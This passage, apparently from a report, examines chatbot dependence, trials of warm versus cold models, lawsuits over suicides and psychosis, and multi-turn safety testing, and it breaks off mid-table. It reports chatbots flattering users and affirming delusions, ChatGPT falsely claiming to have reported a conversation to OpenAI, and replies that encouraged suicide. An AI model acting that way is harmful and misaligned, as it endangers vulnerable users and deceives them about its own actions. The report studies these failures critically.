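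For each person, Kirk and colleagues then checked whether liking and wanting had risen or fallen. In 23% of participants, liking fell while wanting rose. They estimate one extra case of this pattern for every 23 people exposed to warm models rather than cold ones. The estimate is one for every 11 when they compare warm models used for personal conversations with cold models used for politics. They classified people by the direction of change, however slight, so the 23% is not a rate of addiction.

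### Moderate doses and current models

Engagement, attachment and the wish for future AI companionship all peaked at a moderate level of relationship-seeking (around λ = 0.5) and were lower at λ = 1, perhaps because a chatbot that gushes or claims to have had a childhood puts people off. An evaluator who tests only a neutral and an extreme version of a chatbot could therefore miss the most compelling one.

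To measure relationship-seeking in real products, Kirk and colleagues gave 100 prompts to each of 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and had GPT-4.1 score the replies from 1 to 10. Scores rose by 0.95 points a year. The median model from 2025 matched λ = 0.28. They describe this as closest to the dose with the greatest effect, but 0.28 is almost exactly midway between that dose and the unsteered model, and the margin of error (0.22 to 0.39) includes the midpoint. The upward trend is better supported than the claim that the median model is closest to that dose, and neither finding covers models released in 2026.

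Memory made little difference. Participants noticed it, rating the chatbot's memory at 84 out of 100 when it had one and 33 when it didn't. But memory had no effect on how engaging, likeable or helpful they found the chatbot, and only slightly increased their sense that it was a friend. Participants also found warm models without memory more personalised than cold ones, so some of what users attribute to being remembered may come from tone. Memory could still make a chatbot harder to leave for people who would lose years of history, but the trial included no such users.

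The topic mattered more. People who discussed personal matters relied on the chatbot more than those who discussed politics, by 7 points in the first week and 10 in the fourth. Suh and colleagues suspected that this sort of change was behind problematic use, and in this study the topics were assigned at random.

Before the trial, a third of the participants had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, 8% of them weekly and 4% daily. Most had used general-purpose assistants. The one-third figure is far above Anthropic's 2.9%, but it is a share of people over a year, not of conversations.

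### Whether people ended up better off

People felt slightly better (2.5 points out of 100) right after talking to a warm model than after talking to a cold one, and this benefit shrank over the month. Kirk and colleagues also measured depression, anxiety, wellbeing, loneliness and social connection before and after the four weeks, and combined the answers into scores for emotional and social health.

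Warm models made no detectable difference to emotional or social health. The estimated effect was zero standard deviations for emotional health (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) and 0.04 for social health (−0.02 to 0.10). These narrow intervals practically rule out a large average benefit or harm from warmth over four weeks at this level of use. The trial does not show how warmth affects someone who talks to a chatbot for three hours a night.

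Those who talked about personal matters ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who talked about politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. Compared with people who had a single session, the personal group was no worse off, but the politics group had improved by 0.09. (The paper's printed interval for that figure, 0.08 to 0.25, isn't centred on it, so one of the numbers may be wrong.) Kirk and colleagues suggest that personal conversations didn't hurt people but took the place of something more useful. This explanation is tentative because it relies on comparing two studies to which people were not randomly assigned.

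Other research is more favourable. Fang and colleagues cite several studies in which chatbots reduced loneliness even over short periods, including *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* by De Freitas and colleagues. They also cite work in which people who saw chatbots as more human-like often reported better social health. Milton and colleagues mention research by Chandra and others in which people grew more attached to chatbots with longer use but largely kept up their human relationships, a pattern Horton and Wohl would have expected in most television viewers.

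These findings conflict less than they appear to, because they concern different moments. A lonely person may feel real relief after half an hour with a chatbot, and a questionnaire given then will record it. A questionnaire given four weeks later measures whether the person's life has become less lonely, which may not happen even if the chatbot brings relief every night. For some people, that relief is still worth having.

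Loneliness and chatbot use may also each cause the other. Research on internet use, cited by Fang and colleagues, found loneliness to be both a cause and an effect of problematic use. If the same is true of chatbots, a one-time survey will show that lonely people use them more, whichever came first. Researchers who survey the same people repeatedly can at least check whether a rise in loneliness tends to come before or after a rise in use.

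### Doing the work without the chatbot

Users' feelings are a poor guide to how much they depend on a chatbot for tasks. Ines might feel uneasy about balancing an equation without help and still do it well, or feel confident and fail. The obvious test is to take the chatbot away and see what she can do.

*Human–AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (Al-Refai, Colunga Reyes and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2025 experiment of this kind by Bastani and colleagues. Students solved mathematics problems better while they had access to GPT-4, but did worse than the control group when they later worked alone. A teacher would have had no warning from their practice scores, which had gone up. The review also describes a study by Kosmyna and colleagues, in which people who wrote essays with a language model remembered less of what they had just written than people who wrote without one.

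Chatbots don't always have this effect. The review also covers students who used AI-generated practice questions and got higher exam scores than those who didn't. The effect seems to depend on whether students still do the thinking, as they do when they ask for a quiz, or skip it by asking for the answer.

Worse performance becomes dependence when the person still needs the lost skill, so that each use of the chatbot makes the next more necessary. A student who learned less algebra but no longer needs it may never want the chatbot again. The homework company could cause dependence even in pupils who feel no attachment to the app and have never told it anything personal. It could check by giving pupils a short algebra test each month without the app.

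### Whether to call it addiction

Many researchers object to describing dependence on chatbots as addiction. Milton and colleagues, citing a 2025 critique by Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux, warn that applying the symptoms of substance use disorder to chatbot use may treat ordinary behaviour as a disorder. Yankouskaya and colleagues similarly argue that people turn to chatbots for efficiency, support or help with thinking, and that clinical criteria may label this adaptive behaviour as illness.

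The items partly support this objection. "I progressively spend more time on the chatbot" is modelled on tolerance, the need for growing doses of a drug, but it also describes anyone learning to use a new tool. Another item counts turning to the chatbot to relieve helplessness or anxiety towards a problem, although people also turn to a sister or a diary for that relief. The drug comparison also fits Kirk and colleagues' results imperfectly, because higher doses of a drug typically deepen dependence, whereas their participants pulled back from the highest dose. Kirk and colleagues think displacement, in which chatbot use crowds out better activities, may describe their findings better than addiction does.

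Defenders of the addiction framework reply that some people do lose control and need a word for it. These people try to stop and fail, miss sleep, lie about their use and gather in forums such as r/ChatbotAddiction to help each other quit. Clinicians already accept that people can be addicted to gambling, which involves no drug. Tran and colleagues dislike the addiction framework but grant that it is well suited to detecting harmful overuse, and that high scores on the existing scales go with lower wellbeing and disruption to social life or study.

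Both sides could accept a narrower use of the word "addiction". Items about failed attempts to stop and damage to the rest of life are good evidence of some kind of disorder, but items about frequent thoughts, growing use or comfort are good evidence only when the others are also present. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, the average problematic-use score after a week was 1.20, close to the lowest possible. Describing chatbots as addictive in general is not very informative about such users, though dismissing the whole idea as a moral panic doesn't help someone who keeps deleting the app and returning to it. For most purposes, "problematic use" is the safer term because it describes what has gone wrong without implying a known mechanism.

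### Choosing a measure, a comparison group and a duration

The choice of measure depends on how the result will be used. A clinician who wants to know whether Ines can stop should use the items on control, sleep and neglected work, and ask about each one she agrees with. A developer deciding how warm to make a model needs a more sensitive measure, such as separation distress, since hardly anyone will report an unbearable emptiness. The LLM-D12 helps identify which kind of reliance a product tends to produce. With any scale, it helps to add a measure that doesn't depend on opinion, such as hours of sleep, a test taken without the chatbot or the number of people someone saw last week.

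The comparison group should live as users would without the chatbot or feature being studied. To judge whether a companion chatbot helps lonely people, researchers might compare it with no chatbot, a phone call or a local club. To judge a feature, they should compare the product with and without it. A company that only follows its most dependent users and sees them improve has learned almost nothing, because extreme scores tend to drift back toward the average whatever anyone does. In Fang and colleagues' trial, someone whose emotional dependence was one point above average in the first week would be expected to finish about three-quarters of a point above it.

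Researchers can't ethically assign people to become heavy users, but they could ask a random half of willing heavy users to use chatbots less for a few weeks, with support available, and see whether that group becomes less lonely than the rest. This would test the link between time and loneliness much better than another survey.

A trial also has to last long enough for first impressions to wear off. After one session, a company comparing Kirk and colleagues' models would have seen an 11-point advantage for warmth and might have released the warmer model. Over four weeks, most of that advantage turned out to be novelty. We still don't know whether the sadness at the end lasted a day or a month, because the final questions came just as people were losing the chatbot. A better design would measure people beforehand, several times during use, and again some weeks after access ends.

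Even a long, careful trial will provide little evidence about the rarest cases. If 0.15% of users are heavily attached, as OpenAI estimated for ChatGPT, a trial of 2,000 people will include about three of them. All three could be in serious trouble without noticeably changing the average.

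## Judging whether a chatbot contributed to a death, psychosis or other serious harm

Trials are too small to detect the worst outcomes, so anyone investigating a death or a breakdown has to reason from the individual case. It helps to separate fault from causation. A chatbot or its maker is at fault if it did something it shouldn't have, and is a cause if the harm would otherwise not have happened, or would have come later or been milder. A chatbot that tells a suicidal man nobody will miss him is at fault even if he never reads the message. A chatbot can also set off a breakdown without being at fault, for example by correctly telling a woman that her symptoms fit a fatal illness.

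### Five questions for an investigator

- *What came first?* Date the first symptoms, the first change in chatbot use and the harm. Mania makes people sleep less and write more, so a week of all-night chats may be an early symptom of an illness and not its cause.
- *What does the transcript show?* Read all of it, including the replies that discouraged harm, and find out which version of the model wrote them.
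- *What illness or crisis existed before?* Medical records and relatives can answer this better than the chats can.
- *What else changed?* Look for new medication, drugs, lost sleep, a bereavement, or trouble at school or work.
- *What would probably have happened without the chatbot, or with a better one?* A doctor advising a patient to stop will care about the first comparison, and a developer deciding what to fix will care about the second.

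A chatbot may have contributed to harm even if the person was already ill, because ill people may be the ones it affects most. The lack of a diagnosis also doesn't show that a chatbot contributed. In 2018 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) reported that 54% of people who died by suicide in 27 states had no known mental health condition. Mathias Habib, a fifteen-year-old from Lebanon, died in April 2026. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents his family in a suit over his death, says that he had no history of mental health problems and that police found no family or emotional cause. Both statements may be true, but they would also be true of many teenagers who die without ever having used a chatbot.

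### How many deaths to expect if chatbots had no effect

Lawyers for the plaintiffs in San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) put ChatGPT's weekly users in August 2025 at over 700 million, 67.7 million of them in the United States. The CDC's suicide rate for 2023 was 14.1 per 100,000 people. If ChatGPT had no effect at all, and its American users died by suicide at the national rate, we would expect:

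67.7 million × 14.1 / 100,000 ≈ 9,550 deaths a year, or about 183 a week

A suicidal conversation on a dead person's phone is weak evidence that the chatbot caused the death, because people in despair tell a chatbot how they feel, as they might write in a diary. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. If the share is the same among US users, that is about 100,000 Americans a week. ChatGPT's users are not a cross-section of the country, so the true figure could easily be half or double that. It would still be large, and many of those people would leave chats about suicide behind if they died.

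If ChatGPT raised its users' suicide rate by a tenth, about 18 more users would die each week, or over 900 a year, but only one in eleven of the users' suicides would be due to it. If it instead prevented a tenth of suicides, about 165 users would still die by suicide each week, and their families would still find their ChatGPT transcripts.

We can't tell these possibilities apart by counting lawsuits. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports 33 coordinated suits on 1 December 2026, some over nonfatal harm. That is little more than the number of deaths expected in one day. A suit also requires a relative to find the chats and a lawyer to take the case, so the number of suits depends heavily on publicity.

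The same arithmetic applies to psychosis. Jongsma and colleagues pooled international studies in 2019 and estimated about 27 new cases of psychotic disorder per 100,000 people a year. At that rate, about 350 of ChatGPT's American users would develop a psychotic disorder for the first time every week even if ChatGPT had no effect.

A transcript can still show fault, because a reply can be judged without knowing how common such harm is among users. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) describes the last chat of Zane Shamblin, who was 23. Around four in the morning he indicated that it was time to end his life, and ChatGPT's answer included the words "you did good". That reply was wrong, but he had apparently made up his mind before it arrived, so an investigator asking about causation would have to concentrate on the hours and months before.

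Transcripts can also help establish whether a chatbot caused harm in a particular case. If all we know is that a user died, the chatbot is more likely than not to be responsible only if it more than doubles users' risk of death, because only then would more than half of those deaths be ones that would not otherwise have happened. A transcript can make that probability much higher or lower for one person.

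### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine died on 11 April 2025. According to the law firm Tyson & Mendes's summary of the complaint, he began using ChatGPT as a study aid in September 2024. OpenAI says that he had suffered from suicidal thoughts for years before then, and that he told ChatGPT he had raised the dose of a medicine known to carry a risk of such thoughts in young people. The New York Times reported that he had also lost his place on the basketball team and switched to schooling at home because of a bowel illness.

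If OpenAI is right about his history, he had been at risk for years and ChatGPT did not start his suicidal thinking. Even so, he might not have died if he hadn't used it.

OpenAI filed the whole transcript under seal, so the public can't read it and each side can choose its own numbers. OpenAI counts more than 100 times that ChatGPT directed him to seek help. His parents count 1,275 mentions of suicide by ChatGPT and 213 by their son. Neither figure means much alone. Urging someone to call a suicide helpline involves mentioning suicide, so some replies may well appear in both counts. A hundred referrals would also do little good if the replies between them undermined that advice.

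Two other allegations matter more. The complaint alleges that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm and that nobody intervened. If true, this is good evidence that OpenAI was at fault, whatever caused the death. The complaint also alleges that ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his family and advised him against leaving a sign for them to find. This is the most plausible way ChatGPT could have contributed to his death, because his parents might have acted if they had known. Edelson (2026), the parents' law firm, repeats the allegation that ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death and attributes it to misuse, as Kang (2025) reports in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*.

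OpenAI began releasing its notoriously sycophantic GPT-4o update on 24 April, thirteen days after Raine died, which rules out the popular explanation that the update contributed to his death. An earlier version of the model may have had similar faults, but an investigator would have to show that separately.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer, a fourteen-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversation with a Character.AI chatbot that played Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. The company's records and the boy's phone show that the conversations took place, and his mother, Megan Garcia, alleges that they caused his death.

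According to her complaint, he started using the app in April 2023, then withdrew from people and left his basketball team. Later that year, a therapist diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder. This order of events fits her account, but it also fits an illness that was emerging anyway, since many mental illnesses begin in the teens. Another possible factor is that his parents took away his phone shortly before he died, after trouble at school.

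The published chats are mixed evidence. On one occasion when the boy wrote of suicide, the character, speaking as his lover, told him not to talk like that and said she would die if she lost him. This discouraged suicide but also strengthened his attachment to her. In the last exchange, he wrote about coming home to her, and she urged him to come. A person who knew what he had said before might have understood "home" as a reference to suicide. The model may simply have been continuing a love story, so its reply is poor evidence that it was encouraging suicide in any ordinary sense. The better evidence of fault is that a romantic role-play with a fourteen-year-old continued after he had mentioned killing himself.

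Nobody can say what he would have done without the app. The case settled before a jury had to try.

### The Soelberg killing

Fortune (2025) reports that, according to police, Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025 at the home they shared in Greenwich, Connecticut. Adams's estate alleges that ChatGPT intensified his paranoid delusions and helped direct them at her.

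His difficulties began years before OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. Police reports describe drinking, suicide threats and suicide attempts from late 2018, the year he divorced and moved in with his mother. This history makes it very hard to argue that a chatbot caused his illness, but it doesn't rule out that a chatbot focused the illness on a particular target.

Part of the transcript is public because Soelberg posted videos of his chats. In them, ChatGPT told him that his risk of delusion was "near zero", accepted his story that his mother had tried to poison him, and said a restaurant receipt contained symbols connected with her and a demon. These replies are clearly faulty. But Soelberg chose which chats to post, and those contain no discussion of killing her or himself. Her estate says OpenAI has refused to hand over the rest. Without the full transcript, an investigator can't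 tell whether ChatGPT ever advised him to get help, or how his suspicion of his mother began.

The two deaths may also have different causes. A reply that made Soelberg fear his mother bears more directly on her death than on his. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that Soelberg's estate sued about three weeks after his mother's did.

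### Allan Brooks's three weeks

The most complete public record concerns Allan Brooks, a recruiter near Toronto, who survived. In May 2025, he asked ChatGPT to explain the number pi. Over the next 21 days, he spent about 300 hours talking to it and came to believe he had discovered a new kind of mathematics that could break the encryption protecting the internet. He later gave the whole transcript to outsiders.

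Hill and Freedman analysed Brooks's conversation with ChatGPT for the New York Times in *Chatbots Can Go Into a Delusional Spiral* (2025). They found that he had asked for a reality check more than 50 times and that ChatGPT reassured him each time. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, ran automatic classifiers on 200 of ChatGPT's messages. More than 85% showed unwavering agreement, and more than 90% affirmed that Brooks was special. ChatGPT also told Brooks that it had reported the conversation to OpenAI for review, which it could not do.

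Brooks's doubts returned when he described the discovery to a different chatbot, Google's Gemini, which put the chance that it was real near zero. But when the newspaper inserted Gemini and Anthropic's Claude into the middle of his conversation, both went along with the delusion much as ChatGPT had. This suggests that starting a new conversation helped him at least as much as switching to another company's model, so his recovery doesn't prove that a better chatbot would have prevented the episode.

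Causes other than the chatbot remain possible. Brooks had no history of mental illness, but he was using cannabis, sleeping little and skipping meals. Nina Vasan, a psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of the chat, saw signs of a manic episode and thought the cannabis was significant. Brooks replied that he had smoked for decades without trouble, and a therapist later told him he wasn't mentally ill.

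His case gives the strongest grounds of the four for saying that a chatbot contributed. The belief grew out of the conversation itself, he repeatedly gave the chatbot a chance to correct it, and the belief faded soon after another source contradicted it. But this judgement applies to only one man, and his conversation took place after OpenAI had withdrawn the April update.

### What clinicians have seen

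Psychiatrists at the University of California, San Francisco, published a case in 2025 that shows how hard it is to judge a chatbot's role in psychosis, even with medical records and chat logs. A 26-year-old woman with no earlier psychosis came to believe that she could reach her dead brother through a chatbot, which told her she wasn't crazy. She had also been short of sleep and taking prescribed stimulants. Her delusions cleared up in hospital with antipsychotic medication. Three months later she relapsed, after stopping the antipsychotic, restarting the stimulants and continuing her long chatbot sessions.

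When doctors suspect a drug of causing a reaction, they stop it, see whether the reaction goes away, and occasionally see whether it returns when the patient takes the drug again. This woman's history resembles such a test, but at least two other things changed when she relapsed, so it can't isolate the chatbot's effect.

Keith Sakata, a psychiatrist at the same university, reported treating 12 patients in 2025 with psychosis-like symptoms linked to long chatbot use. Most were young adults with underlying vulnerabilities. His case series has no comparison group, and a psychiatrist who becomes known for the subject will see more such cases. The Human Line Project, a support group, says that over 60% of its members had no history of mental illness. However, people join because they believe a chatbot harmed them, and those with a long psychiatric history may be less inclined to blame one.

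Danish researchers avoided some of this selection by searching the psychiatric records of nearly 54,000 patients in one region. One of the researchers, Søren Dinesen Østergaard, had suggested in 2023 that chatbots might trigger delusions. The team found 38 patients, about 7 in 10,000, whose notes described possible harm from using a chatbot, most often worsening delusions. The true number is probably higher, because clinicians rarely asked about chatbots and could record only what patients mentioned. But a note that a patient's delusions worsened during heavy use doesn't establish that the use was responsible. The records also described patients who used chatbots for company or to understand their illness.

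OpenAI estimates that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million users, that would be 560,000 people. This is not a count of people whom ChatGPT has made ill, since roughly one person in 300 worldwide has schizophrenia, and some of them use ChatGPT.

In a few cases, the mechanism is unrelated to attachment or flattery. A sixty-year-old man consulted ChatGPT about his diet, replaced table salt with sodium bromide for three months, and arrived at hospital paranoid and hallucinating from bromide poisoning. His doctors could explain the psychosis chemically, but without his chat log they could not confirm exactly what ChatGPT had told him.

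A 2026 review in *JMIR Mental Health*, by researchers at Northeastern University London and King's College London, covers both companion chatbots and general-purpose assistants. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing to Billions of Users* that the review links emotional relationships with chatbots to addiction-like attachment, worsening symptoms, harmful advice and suicidal acts, but also lists possible benefits such as short-term reductions in loneliness. Because the review draws on existing research, any weaknesses in that research also affect its conclusions. The article's headline says that chatbots "appear to be causing" serious harm, which is a stronger claim than the links the article describes.

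### Cause, aggravation or subject matter

These cases have three possible explanations. The chatbot may have caused psychosis in someone who would otherwise have stayed well, worsened or prolonged an illness that was present or would have developed anyway, or merely supplied the content of the delusions. Delusions have long featured the technology of the day, and a patient who might once have believed that the radio was sending them messages may now believe that ChatGPT is.

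The third reading must be true of some patients, because so many people use chatbots. But it does not easily explain the cases of Brooks and Soelberg. When they asked ChatGPT whether they were imagining things, it told them they were not, which a radio cannot do. The feedback loop that has been proposed between an agreeable chatbot and a suspicious user depends on the chatbot's ability to answer, though Dohnány and colleagues tested that loop only in simulation.

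The evidence for the first reading is thinner. Supporting it would require cases of people who had no vulnerability, which a blank medical history can't establish. Brooks and the woman in San Francisco come closest, but both had lost sleep and were taking a substance that can bring on psychosis. The study of logs from 19 people who had been through delusional spirals doesn't provide this evidence either, because every log already contained a delusion.

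The second reading, that chatbots aggravate existing illness, fits best. Soelberg was in trouble years before ChatGPT existed, the Danish records mostly describe existing patients getting worse, and in each of the well-documented chats the model endorsed beliefs that a relative or a doctor would have questioned. Aggravation is still serious if it leads someone with a manageable illness to kill.

Better studies could distinguish between the three. If chatbots cause many new cases, first episodes of psychosis should become more common as use spreads, and researchers could check this in countries with good health registers. They could also compare how new patients and similar healthy people had used chatbots. They would need to date the use from logs and count only the months before the first symptoms. Otherwise they would mistake sleepless chatbot use brought on by early mania for the cause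 of the mania.

### People who say a chatbot kept them alive

Lawsuits and case reports do not record deaths that a chatbot prevented. Maples and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,006 students who had used Replika for at least a month, and 30 of them (3%) said, without being asked, that it had stopped them from attempting suicide.

Like the allegations in court, these accounts depend on what someone thinks would have happened otherwise. Some of the 30 might have rung a friend or let the moment pass. The survey also covered only current users, so it missed anyone who had died or had given up the app because it made things worse. But a survivor can at least describe what went through their mind, which is more than any investigator can learn about Raine or Setzer. Someone who accepts a grieving parent's account of causation but dismisses these students' accounts would need to explain why.

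A chatbot's benefits don't excuse its faults either. If it saved thirty people and encouraged another to die, its developer would still have to correct the kind of replies that person received, and could presumably do so while still helping people like the other thirty.

### Where the courts stand in December 2026

No court appears to have found a chatbot company liable for a user's death or psychosis. On 1 December 2026, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* described the families as still learning whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

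The most frequently cited ruling came in May 2025, when a federal judge in Florida let most of Garcia's suit go ahead. The judge was "not prepared" at that stage to hold that a chatbot's output is speech protected by the First Amendment, and allowed product liability claims about the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. At that stage, a judge assumes the allegations are true and asks whether the law would offer a remedy, so the ruling contains no finding about what caused Setzer's death. Character.AI agreed in January 2026 to settle Garcia's suit and others, according to Tech Justice Law, so no court will make that finding.

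Most of the litigation against OpenAI is now in San Francisco. In February 2026 San Francisco Superior Court coordinated twelve suits, including those of Raine's parents, Adams's estate and Brooks. OpenAI supported the move, while Raine's parents and Adams's estate opposed it. Coordination puts similar cases before one judge to save work and is not a ruling on their merits. By July there were about two dozen suits, and Swift (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that lawyers expected 50 or more and that the litigation could last for years. The cases are at an early stage. Judge Ethan Schulman approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers only in August, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

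The plaintiffs' papers need the same care as any other allegation. Their November 2025 memorandum attributes "AI-related delusional disorder" to the injured or dead person in all eight of its cases, including Raine. This is not a recognised diagnosis, and the better-known allegations about Raine concern suicidal thoughts, not delusions. The memorandum also gives one man's age as 32 in one place and 26 in another.

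Two interim orders from April 2026 show how far judges have gone. Federal judge Richard Seeborg refused to pause the suit by Soelberg's estate while the state cases proceed. According to the Daily Journal, he noted that a failure-to-warn claim depends on which risks the company knew about, and that these may differ between self-harm and harm to others. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that a California judge ordered OpenAI to keep a man's account suspended for a few weeks after his former girlfriend said ChatGPT had fed his delusions about her. A temporary order like this responds to a possible danger and doesn't decide who is to blame.

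The coordinated suits apply traditional theories of product liability to a new technology, as National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) points out. If the suits reach a jury, the families will have to persuade it that a defect or a careless decision was a substantial factor in the harm. They will not have to prove that the chatbot was the only cause, but they will still have to address what would have happened without that defect or decision.

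States might win the newest lawsuits against OpenAI without any court having to decide what caused a particular death. On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued the company in their own state's courts, following Florida in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes the main charge as making unfounded claims of safety, particularly to parents. The complaints cite suicides, violence and delusions as examples, and treat sycophancy and imitated emotion as ways of building dependency. But a deception claim depends mainly on what the company told the public and what it knew at the time.

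## Testing and correcting a chatbot's behaviour in long conversations

In the simplest safety test, a company sends the chatbot one message and scores the reply. This works for requests that are dangerous in themselves, but it can miss relational harm and delusional spirals, which build up over many messages that may each look fine. For example, one sympathetic reply to Ines's complaint about a friend does no damage, but if the chatbot replies the same way to twenty complaints, it may help to end the friendship.

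Anthropic tested its Claude models on both single messages and multi-turn conversations about suicide and self-harm. Claude Opus 4.1 responded appropriately to 97.2% of single messages that signalled clear risk, but in only 56% of multi-turn scenarios. Its successor from November 2025, Opus 4.5, scored slightly higher on single messages (98.6%) and much higher in multi-turn scenarios (86%). The multi-turn test also applies a stricter standard, which includes whether Claude asks clarifying questions and offers resources without being overbearing. Conversation length therefore doesn't explain all of the difference between the single-message and multi-turn scores.

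A model's input includes its own earlier replies, and it tends to stay consistent with them. To test whether newer models can break out of a bad pattern, Anthropic had them take over midway through real conversations that users had shared, some of which older Claude models had handled poorly. Opus 4.1 responded appropriately 36% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 73% and Opus 4.5 91%.

### Building a multi-turn test

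Cases in which something went wrong are a good source of user profiles. In *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*, Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) collected 18 such cases, three each for addiction, anorexia, depression, homicide, psychosis and suicide. They used GPT-5 to extract what the chatbot had done in each case and what followed, and then to generate variations for users of different ages, genders and incomes. Each case had five variations for each of 24 demographic groups, which produced 2,160 scenarios. Some of the original cases rest on allegations in lawsuits, which is acceptable because testers need only plausible failures, even if no one has proven that the chatbot caused the harm.

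A good profile should also contain things the user won't say at first. Tomas's profile might specify that he likes his aunt, hasn't told her about the separation, and would ring her if someone suggested it twice. The tester also needs profiles of people who are fine, because without them the tester can't count how often the chatbot intervenes needlessly.

Testers also need a person or a model to write the user's messages. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues had GPT-5 write them in advance, following clinical models of how each condition worsens. One script follows Mia, a young child who starts by chatting about her puppy. Later she is tired in maths and hides the chatbot from her teacher, and by the last stage she is crying and threatening to smash her tablet because the chatbot won't answer. A fixed script gives every model the same messages, but Mia gets worse no matter how well the chatbot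 responds.

The alternative is to have a model play the user and react to each reply. Steenstra, Pedrelli and colleagues (2026) went further and gave their simulated patients with alcohol use disorder thoughts and feelings that changed during the conversation. They had six AI agents act as therapists and assessed the sessions for quality of care and risk.

Testers should run the conversation in the actual product, with its system prompt and memory, over several sessions. Many published tests leave these out because developers want to know how the model behaves on its own. Those tests help developers improve the model, but they don't show what Tomas would experience. Testers should also run each profile several times, since the same model can reply differently to the same message.

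A rubric has to cover the whole conversation as well as single replies. For Tomas, it might include whether the chatbot detected that he had stopped mentioning friends, whether it ever presented itself as a substitute for them, and whether it kept talking with him after he said something alarming. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues gave their judging model, GPT-5-mini, a description of the scenario and one exchange at a time, without the earlier messages. They did this to keep each rating independent, but the model therefore could not detect when a chatbot repeated itself or slowly gave way.

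Finally, clinicians should rate a sample of conversations without seeing the model's ratings. Raw agreement between the two can be misleading, because if the clinicians and the judging model each pass 80% of conversations, they will agree 68% of the time even if their verdicts are unrelated (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* reports that the experts who rated ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI disagreed with each other up to 29% of the time. We can hardly expect a judging model to agree with experts more often than they agree with each other, and the rubric may need revising where the experts disagree.

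### What scripted users and human testers found

Archiwaranguprok and colleagues ran their scripts on four models, which produced 157,054 exchanges. Leaving out the opening small talk, GPT-5-mini judged that 53% of replies improved the user's situation, 10% made no difference and 37% made it worse. The average hides large differences between models:

| Model | Replies that improved matters, average over six conditions | At the first signs of trouble (stage 1) | At an advanced stage (stage 4) |
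|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.7% | 76.4% | 93.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 57.2% | 44.3% | 67.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 43.8% | 35.9% | 48.5% |
| Euryale, popular for role-play | 25.8% | 26.0% | 26.8% |

GPT-5's lead is large, but GPT-5 also wrote the users' messages, and a smaller model from the same family judged the results. The comparison between stages is more informative. Three of the four models did clearly better once the trouble was obvious than at the first signs. Addiction was GPT-5's weakest condition (71.6%), perhaps because a child calling a chatbot her secret best friend doesn't sound like an emergency.

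The paper also says that three models deteriorated severely at stage 5, the most extreme, but only Euryale seems to have done worse there than its own average on homicide. That average is the fairer comparison because only the homicide scripts have a fifth stage, and the models handled homicide badly throughout. Gemma did better at stage 5 than its homicide average (51.1% against 37.8%), and Llama did about the same (21.8% against 23.6%).

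Human testers were more critical of how chatbots handled long conversations. For Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025), researchers and Stanford psychiatrists posed as teenagers with conditions including anxiety, eating disorders and psychosis. They tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI, using teen accounts where available. The chatbots often responded well to a single explicit statement. When symptoms emerged gradually over longer conversations, they missed warning signs, offered physical or lifestyle explanations and got sidetracked. Common Sense Media rated the risk "unacceptable" and advised teenagers not to use chatbots for emotional support.

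These conclusions describe patterns rather than rates, and the testers did not follow any real teenagers. The conclusions also seem to conflict with the finding that models improve at later stages. But users in the scripts became more explicit as the conversation grew longer, and these clearer signals could easily have hidden any harm caused by length. A tester can separate the two effects by placing the same ambiguous message at turn 3 in some conversations and at turn 60 in others.

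Science News' *As teens in crisis turn to AI chatbots, simulated chats highlight risks* reports a test by the paediatrician Ryan Brewster and colleagues of 25 popular chatbots. They used three scenarios from health worker training, in which a teenager faces self-harm, sexual assault or substance use. General-purpose assistants failed to refer the teenager to suitable help, such as a helpline, in about a quarter of conversations. Companion chatbots did worse on all five measures, including empathy, which is supposed to be their strength. One chatbot told a suicidal user to go ahead. Each chatbot was tested only once on each scenario, for a total of 75 conversations, so the study can support the broad comparison between general-purpose and companion chatbots but not a ranking of products. Brewster and colleagues also didn't test clinicians on the same scenarios.

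### System-card scores for emotional reliance

OpenAI tests emotional reliance separately from mental health and self-harm. A model plays a difficult user, the conversation develops in response to ChatGPT's replies, and OpenAI reports the share of ChatGPT's messages that comply with its policies. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) compares four successive models:

| Model | Emotional reliance | Self-harm | Mental health |
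|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 97.6% | 84.2% | 81.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 99.2% | 97.6% | 100% |
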